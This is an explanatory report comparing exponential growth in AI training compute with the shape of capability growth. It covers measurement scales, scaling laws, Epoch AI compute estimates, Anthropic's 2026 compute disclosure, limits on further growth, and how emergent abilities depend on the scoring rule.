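# Growth in computing power and growth in machine intelligence compared

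## What is being compared, and what would "linear" and "exponential" mean?

Training artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT takes an enormous amount of calculation, and developers have increased that amount exponentially for more than a decade. Over the same years, the systems have gone from completing sentences to carrying out long pieces of skilled work. Observers disagree about how to describe this improvement. Some call it exponential, like the growth in computing power behind it. Others call it linear, or expect it to level off along an S-shaped curve. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what the words refer to. Two people can describe the same systems differently and both be right, because one plots ability against computing power and the other against time, or because they measure ability on different kinds of scale.

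### Making and running a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple connected units, where each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make such a model in stages, starting with pretraining. Developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right answer would have received a higher probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

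A later stage, reinforcement learning, works on whole outputs. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

Running the finished model is called inference. Inference used to take far less computation than training, but "reasoning" models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computation.

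Compute is the amount of this calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. People in the industry also use the word for the chips themselves. Developers use training compute to produce a model, and the model uses inference compute each time it answers a question or works on a task. The distinction matters when comparing compute with capability because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains of the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, while more recent gains have come increasingly from the later training stages and extra compute at the time of use.

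Developers now often place models inside a scaffold (software that supplies memory, tools and a loop in which to act), and the same report describes the resulting agents as "designed to pursue goals". People therefore also ask whether these systems are agents, which choose actions for their expected effect on some outcome, or tools, which produce an output on request and leave outcomes to the user. The answer affects what growth in capability would mean, since greater capability lets a tool do more of what its user wants but makes an agent better at achieving whatever it aims at.

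The measure of capability closest to the training process is loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. It is calculated by averaging −ln *p* over the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25% on the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

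Few people care about next-token prediction for its own sake, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models, usually by the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GPQA, a well-known benchmark, consists of graduate-level science questions. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and a benchmark is called saturated when the leading models score too close to that limit for it to distinguish between them. Scores also tend to overstate how useful models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and usefulness in real work, so even a clear trend in scores may be a poor guide to the trend in what people can do with the systems.

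### Capability against compute, and capability against time

Growth in capability can be measured against compute or over time. Measuring it against compute shows the returns on that resource. Growth over time also depends on how fast developers accumulate compute and on any improvements they make to their methods.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) shows how much the answers can differ. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. One chart plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose in a straight line along a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore took several times as much compute as the one before, and the essay presents the charts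 as evidence of severe diminishing returns. It also notes that GPT-3 was perceptibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor.

Progress over time need not be slow, because a company that multiplies its compute every year can move along such a line at a steady pace for as long as it can pay. The essay concludes that progress is impressive as a function of time even if not as a function of resources. It adds that a system's real-world value may rise much faster than technical measures of its quality, which would make the investment sensible despite very poor returns on those measures. Economic value is therefore a third quantity that could go on the vertical axis, and exponential growth in one of the three does not imply exponential growth in the others.

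### The shapes of growth

Six forms of growth come up in the debate. In the formulas below, *y* is the quantity that grows, *x* is either time or compute, and the other letters are constants.

| Form | Formula | What happens as x rises | Axes on which it is a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + b·x | Adding 1 to x adds a fixed amount to y | Ordinary axes |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | Multiplying x by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to y | Logarithmic horizontal axis |
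| Power law | y = a·x^k | Multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor | Both axes logarithmic |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(b·x) | Adding 1 to x multiplies y by a fixed factor | Logarithmic vertical axis |
| Hyperbolic | y = a/(c − x) | Each doubling of y takes half as long as the last; y becomes infinite at x = c | None of these |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | y = L/(1 + e^(−b·(x − m))) | Nearly exponential at first, steepest at x = m, then flattening towards a ceiling L | None of these |

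In everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast", but the definition is about constant percentage growth. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles every six months therefore appears as a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same quantity looks almost flat and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge. This happens wherever the chart ends, so the apparent take-off point is an artefact of the range plotted. When people in the field describe AI progress as regular, they usually have the logarithmic chart in mind. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the researcher joelbkr defends extending those lines because they have predicted events better than most people's hunches, and suggests doublings every three to seven months as a starting guess for many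 different abilities.

A straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes can make weak returns look strong. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 graphs of loss against compute. Software had cropped and stretched the axes so that the line ran from corner to opposite corner, as it would have for almost any power law. Readers can find the rate only from the numbers on the axes, which show that compute rose a millionfold while the loss fell from 6 to 3. If one defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, accuracy grew as roughly the 1/20th power of compute (*k* = 0.05 in the table).

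Exponential and logistic growth are the hardest forms to tell apart. A logistic quantity at 1% of its ceiling is still growing at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of its ceiling it is growing at 90% of that rate. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling lies, or whether there is one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Most people who plot these horizons fit an exponential curve to them. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fits a logistic curve to the same data and places its steepest point in June 2025, after which growth on that curve slows, though the paper acknowledges that a plateau is not certain.

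A good fit to past data is weak evidence for a formula, because a more flexible formula can nearly always fit the same data more closely. A stricter test is how well the formula predicts results that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to several curves, including a linear and a hyperbolic one, on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four.

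### One input, several shapes

If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that starts with *C* has *C*·5^t after *t* years. Fivefold is a round figure; Forethought cites an estimate of fourfold.

Suppose compute grows fivefold each year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, at 10 points for every tenfold increase, it gains 10·log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, every year, which is linear growth. If capability is instead proportional to the square root of compute, it multiplies by √5, or about 2.24, every year, which is exponential growth.

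| Year | Compute | Capability if logarithmic (points gained) | Capability if square root (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 25 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 21 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 625 | 28 | 25 |

Both columns have diminishing returns to compute. In the square-root case, a developer must quadruple its compute to double capability, but capability still grows exponentially over time. Any power law gives this result when compute grows exponentially, because an exponential raised to a fixed power is still an exponential. The power determines the speed, so knowing that growth is exponential gives almost no information about whether it is fast. With the 1/20th power from OpenAI's loss graphs, fivefold annual growth in compute raises accuracy by about 8% a year, which doubles it in between eight and nine years.

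The pace of capability growth also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled each year, the logarithmic case would yield 3 points a year instead of 7, and the square-root case 41% growth instead of 124%. Capability would grow more slowly even though the relationship between compute and capability had not changed.

The same example can produce the S-shape. Suppose a model's benchmark score follows a logistic curve as it gains points in the logarithmic column, reaching 50% at 14 points gained. With a suitable steepness, the yearly scores are 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97%. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that progress had surged and then stalled, although the model had gained 7 points every year.

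### Scales with and without a true zero

The worked example relies on the assumption that "points" of capability mean something, and that 25 can be five times as much capability as 5. Whether this makes sense depends on the type of scale. The psychologist Stevens set out the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a committee of British scientists had debated for seven years without agreeing on whether human sensation can be measured. He sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

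An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and any other numbers that preserved the ranking would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. But its zero is a convention, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful too. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the hotter object is about 10% hotter.

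Exponential growth means multiplication by a constant factor, so the word has a definite meaning only on a ratio scale. Suppose an oven reads 10, 20, 40 and 80 °C at successive minutes, doubling each time. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68, 104 and 176, and the factor rises from 1.36 to 1.69. On both scales, each rise is twice the previous one, so an interval scale is enough to establish whether something is speeding up, slowing down or moving in a straight line. An ordinal scale is not enough, because its numbers record only which model is better. Squaring them all or taking their logarithms turns a straight line into a curve while keeping every model's rank.

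Stevens thought that intelligence tests were ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales, which have a true zero. By that standard, plotting a measure of capability on a logarithmic axis assumes that the measure has a true zero. But Stevens also allowed that psychologists often got fruitful results from statistics that their scales did not strictly justify. People who chart AI progress can make a similar defence, though there is a strong argument that no existing measure of capability is even an interval scale.

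Compute does not have this difficulty because it is a count of operations. Zero means that no calculation took place, and twice as many FLOP is twice as much compute.

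## How fast is the computing power behind AI growing?

Most leading developers don't disclose how much compute they use to train their models, so nearly all published figures are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders base these estimates either on the size of the model and its training text or on the hardware used to train it.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (or weight), a multiplication and an addition. In training, calculating how to adjust each weight takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The essay *Scaling laws as governance clocks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their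 parameters for each token, so N counts only those active parameters.

When a developer hides those numbers, outsiders can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the utilisation (the share of top speed that the chips actually reach). The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and it is about half as fast on the more precise 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s running for 90 days with 16-bit numbers would carry out about 8 × 10^25 operations. With 50,000 chips and 8-bit numbers, the total would be 3 × 10^26. An outsider who is wrong by a factor of two about the number of chips and also assumes the wrong number format can therefore be wrong by a factor of four about the compute.

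The example also shows a weakness of FLOP as a unit. Compute has a true zero, but a plain count of FLOP gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one, even though the 8-bit operation is less work.

### Growth in the largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, it estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and it has multiplied the compute of the leading models by about 10,000. The growth began well before language models dominated the field. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4 times a year since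 2010.

Fivefold annual growth is well supported for 2020 to 2025 but closer to an extrapolation for 2026. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If fivefold growth had continued from there, the largest run by December 2026 would have been around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a run may exist, but Epoch AI's figures include no public estimate of one.

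### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using better ones or running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips has probably contributed most since 2018. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, while the computing power they use at any moment has grown by about 2.4 times a year. Together, these rates give growth of about 3.4 times a year, which does not fully account for the fivefold headline figure.

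Splitting the growth into higher spending and better price-performance matches the total more closely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these imply that computing power grows 5.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from more performance per dollar. The two estimates cover different periods, so the match is partly luck, but the split is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

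The familiar comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Douglas and Verstyuk, in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), note that computing speed per dollar has improved at roughly the same rate. According to a study they cite, the compute used to train landmark AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, only slightly faster than Moore's law, and every six months from 2010 to 2022.

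| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 2 years | 6× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 1.7 years | 7× |
| Training compute of landmark systems, 1952–2010 | 1.6× | 18 months | 10× |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | 7 months | 525× |
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | 3,125× |

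AI chips still improve at about the pace of Moore's law, but around 2010 developers began to buy far more of them. Douglas and Verstyuk illustrate the shift with Nvidia's revenue, which was equivalent to 3% of all US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Growth from buying more chips cannot go on as long as Moore's law has, because once AI accounts for the whole computing budget, spending on it can rise only if the budget does.

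### A company's total compute

A leading developer uses only a small part of its computing power for any single training run. The rest goes to experiments, runs that never become products and serving users. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimates that OpenAI's capacity on those dates was equivalent to 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which means it grew about fourfold a year.

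For the last of these figures, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million. Because the two methods use different inputs and agree closely, OpenAI's total is better known than the compute in most individual models. Other companies' totals are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

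If 1.7 million H100s ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would carry out about 4 × 10^28 8-bit operations, roughly 80 times the estimate for training Grok 4. A company with that capacity could make its largest training run several times larger without buying more chips, if it gave up other uses. It could also keep its largest run the same size while its total compute quadrupled. The size of a company's largest run and its total compute can therefore grow at different rates for years.

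Data on spending are more recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Since a dollar buys more computing power each year, computing capacity has probably grown faster than spending.

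Few companies have published how they divide their compute. Epoch AI calculates from press reports of Anthropic's accounts that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report three things, including how they allocate compute. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), reports that, by the company's figures for one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of research and development compute and research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. Neither set of figures separates the final training runs from the experiments that preceded them.

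Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that by the end of that year manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Counting operations misses some of the improvement, because an AI agent's speed also depends on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year on a measure that includes both, while the plain count of operations grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

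### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that outsiders had been overestimating the size of its training runs. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a month after OpenAI published its own. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier of capability. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

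In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of the Claude models, revised them. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on about 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov also now assumes that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, rather than 8-bit numbers and 50,000. Both sets of assumptions had seemed reasonable, but the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of four.

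When computing power grows fivefold a year, a fourfold error in an estimate equals about ten months of growth. Its effect on the growth rate depends on which estimates were wrong. If outsiders had overestimated the computing power behind every model since 2020 by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. If they were right about 2020 but four times too high about 2026, growth over those six years would fall from 5 to about 4 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Secrecy has increased since 2020, so the recent estimates are more likely to be wrong, and the true rate is probably closer to 4 than the headline figure is.

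However, Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that took more than 10^26 FLOP. A smaller model may also have learned partly from a larger model's outputs, and its own total might then leave out much of the compute its abilities depend on.

The disclosure gives reason to doubt estimates of compute inferred from a model's capability. Some frontier Claude models in 2026 used less than a fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, which was a year older. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and considers compute a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders had assumed. This affects regulation because some laws cover models based on their training compute. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

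### What could slow the growth

Training runs are getting longer, but Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer that waits so long is using old chips and methods by the end. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. If they then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

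Power and construction limit how many chips can work in one place. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, growth from late 2026 will have slowed to about 2.2 times a year, from 3.3 times before. Developers can get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

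Chip supply is already growing more slowly than the leading laboratories' compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

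The leading laboratories have taken a growing share of the chips produced, so their computing power has grown faster than chip production. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

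Speeding up that supply would take a lot of money. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, though part of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Once the laboratories can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the supply, continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of the current output of the United States. Epoch AI regards this as feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

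Lenders are still financing the growth in AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, guaranteed much of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest block of guaranteed chip debt but demanded 8.5% on a smaller block that had no guarantee and ranked lower for repayment. The analysis concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. It is good evidence for the next year or two, but lenders who can provide $50 billion for one company may not be able to provide several trillion a year for the industry.

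Even if investment stopped rising, compute would continue to grow. Companies would still add chips every year, and at the current rate of improvement, each year's purchases would provide 49% more computing power than the previous year's. The total stock would eventually grow at about that rate, which is close to Moore's law.

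## What does ten times more compute buy?

At the growth rates estimated above, leading developers multiply their training compute by ten every 17 to 20 months. The gain from ten times more compute depends on whether it is used for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference. Researchers have studied pretraining longest and can predict its gains best.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

OpenAI's 2020 graphs of loss against compute come from the research that made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when the model, its training text or its training compute grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and details of the network's design, such as its depth, made little difference. For compute, the formula is

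L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant equal to about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The table applies it to a training run the size of GPT-3's and to larger ones.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 1.77 | 17% |
| 10 times more | 1.58 | 21% |
| 100 times more | 1.40 | 25% |
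| 1,000,000 times more | 0.89 | 41% |

Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute, which is the increase shown in OpenAI's graphs.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because with enough compute it would bring the loss almost to zero, and nothing can predict every next word of a text. Later scaling laws therefore include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the floor and only the part of the loss above it shrinks. Adding a floor changes the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law without a floor. The 11% cut therefore applies to the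 whole loss, and the part above the floor falls by a larger percentage.

The best-known law with a floor comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It treats the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives a loss of 1.94, made up of the floor of 1.69, another 0.08 because the model is finite and 0.16 because its training text is. If a developer spends ten times more compute and divides the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the part above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by about 30%. The total falls only from 1.94 to 1.86, which is less than 4%. Whether ten times more compute buys a lot or a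 little thus depends partly on whether one counts the floor, and nobody can observe the floor directly. (Kaplan and Hoffmann used different texts and split them into tokens differently, so their percentages are comparable but their raw losses are not.)

The two teams also disagreed about how to spend the extra compute. By one of Kaplan's fits, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 7.6 times as large and train it on only 1.3 times as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's result by copying the original training schedule and leaving the model's last layer out of the parameter count. Kaplan's recommendation therefore depended largely on the experimental set-up.

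Scaling laws can predict loss well over one range of compute, but they may not hold beyond it. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares Kaplan's scaling law with Hoffmann's and finds that their slopes are similar between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP but diverge strongly outside that range. The largest known training runs use more than ten thousand times as much compute as the top of that range. Both laws also assume that methods stay the same, but loss has fallen across successive models since 2022 because of better methods as well as more compute.

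### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay that called these returns severely diminishing, the philosopher Toby Ord considers how much compute a given improvement requires. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above three.

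Benchmark scores that rise with the logarithm of compute, as o1's did, can take even more compute to improve. If each gain of ten percentage points took ten times more compute, going from 30% to 80% would take 100,000 times more. Computer scientists associate this kind of exponential growth with brute force, such as trying every combination of a lock.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim about intelligence in general in the essay *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The claim has no exact meaning without a scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can make it true by definition. For example, if a model's chance of solving any given task follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, a tester can define ability as the model's position on the log-compute axis,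 which makes ability logarithmic in compute.

When the exponent is this small, a power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithm in the data. If one quantity grows as the 1/20th power of compute and another grows logarithmically, starting at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the first by 41% and the second by 35%. The gap becomes wide only after a millionfold increase, which raises them by 100% and 69%.

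Computers gave returns of this kind before language models existed. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied five uses of computers, including chess, Go and weather prediction. They found that performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially, and that computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement. Weather services kept buying faster computers despite these returns, presumably because slightly better forecasts are very valuable to the people who depend on them.

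Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in games between them. Each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds against its original version by about ten, so if its rating grows linearly, its odds grow exponentially.

The main reply to Ord is that small technical gains can be very useful. Altman argues in his essay that the social and economic value of a linear rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Figures from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, can be used to support either Ord or this reply. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. CSET extrapolates that a billion dollars would raise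 it to about 80% and a trillion to only 90%. The last step costs a thousand times more for ten percentage points, but it also halves the number of failures, and CSET acknowledges that a relatively small improvement may "unlock" a valuable or dangerous capability. Users had already beaten the extrapolated scores by applying existing models more inventively.

Large pretraining runs have not always produced such gains. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest known pretraining runs at the time, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI probably gave GPT-4.5 little effective reinforcement learning and xAI probably had weaker methods than its rivals.

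Ord accepts a second reply, that developers can meet exponentially growing compute requirements while their supply of compute also grows exponentially, and the essay suggests that early supporters of scaling were impressed by how far budgets could still rise. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord called the gains "naturally time-limited" because the inputs cannot grow exponentially forever, and added that this growth may be hiding fundamental weaknesses in how the systems learn. The two sides largely agree about how much compute an improvement takes but disagree about how much the improvement is worth, which loss does not measure.

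### How smooth gains become sudden ones

A small improvement can matter a lot, partly because most useful work has several steps. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, so users can often rely on it instead of having to check everything.

In the table below, the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The halving is an assumption chosen for illustration.

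| Compute | Success on one step | Success on ten steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |

In the second column, returns diminish from the start. In the third, they first increase and then diminish, and in the last column returns are still increasing. Someone who tested only 100-step tasks would see no improvement over the first hundredfold increase in compute and might conclude that scaling had failed. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. A model that detects and corrects its errors does better than the table shows, and one that repeats the same error in related steps can produce a different pattern.

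*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, drew attention to sudden gains. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at about 13 billion parameters, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

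Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this interpretation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the sharpness came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like the ten-step column above. When they scored GPT-3's answers by how many edits would correct them, performance improved gradually with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. They also produced "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a similarly strict rule.

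Small tests make the jumps look even sharper. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer's team explains many of the jumps convincingly, and Wei's team had already noticed part of the explanation, since loss on some emergent tasks fell steadily while accuracy stayed flat. But all-or-nothing scoring often reflects what matters in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. A model can therefore improve smoothly while what people can do with it changes abruptly. To predict such a change, forecasters would need to know the model's accuracy on each step, how many steps the work involves and how errors combine. For most real work, nobody knows these things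 in advance.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Researchers usually measure reinforcement learning by the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%, so returns must flatten eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

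R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, a run that has used a tenth of M has made 9% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute brings the gain to 50%, the next tenfold increase to 91% and the one after that to 99%.

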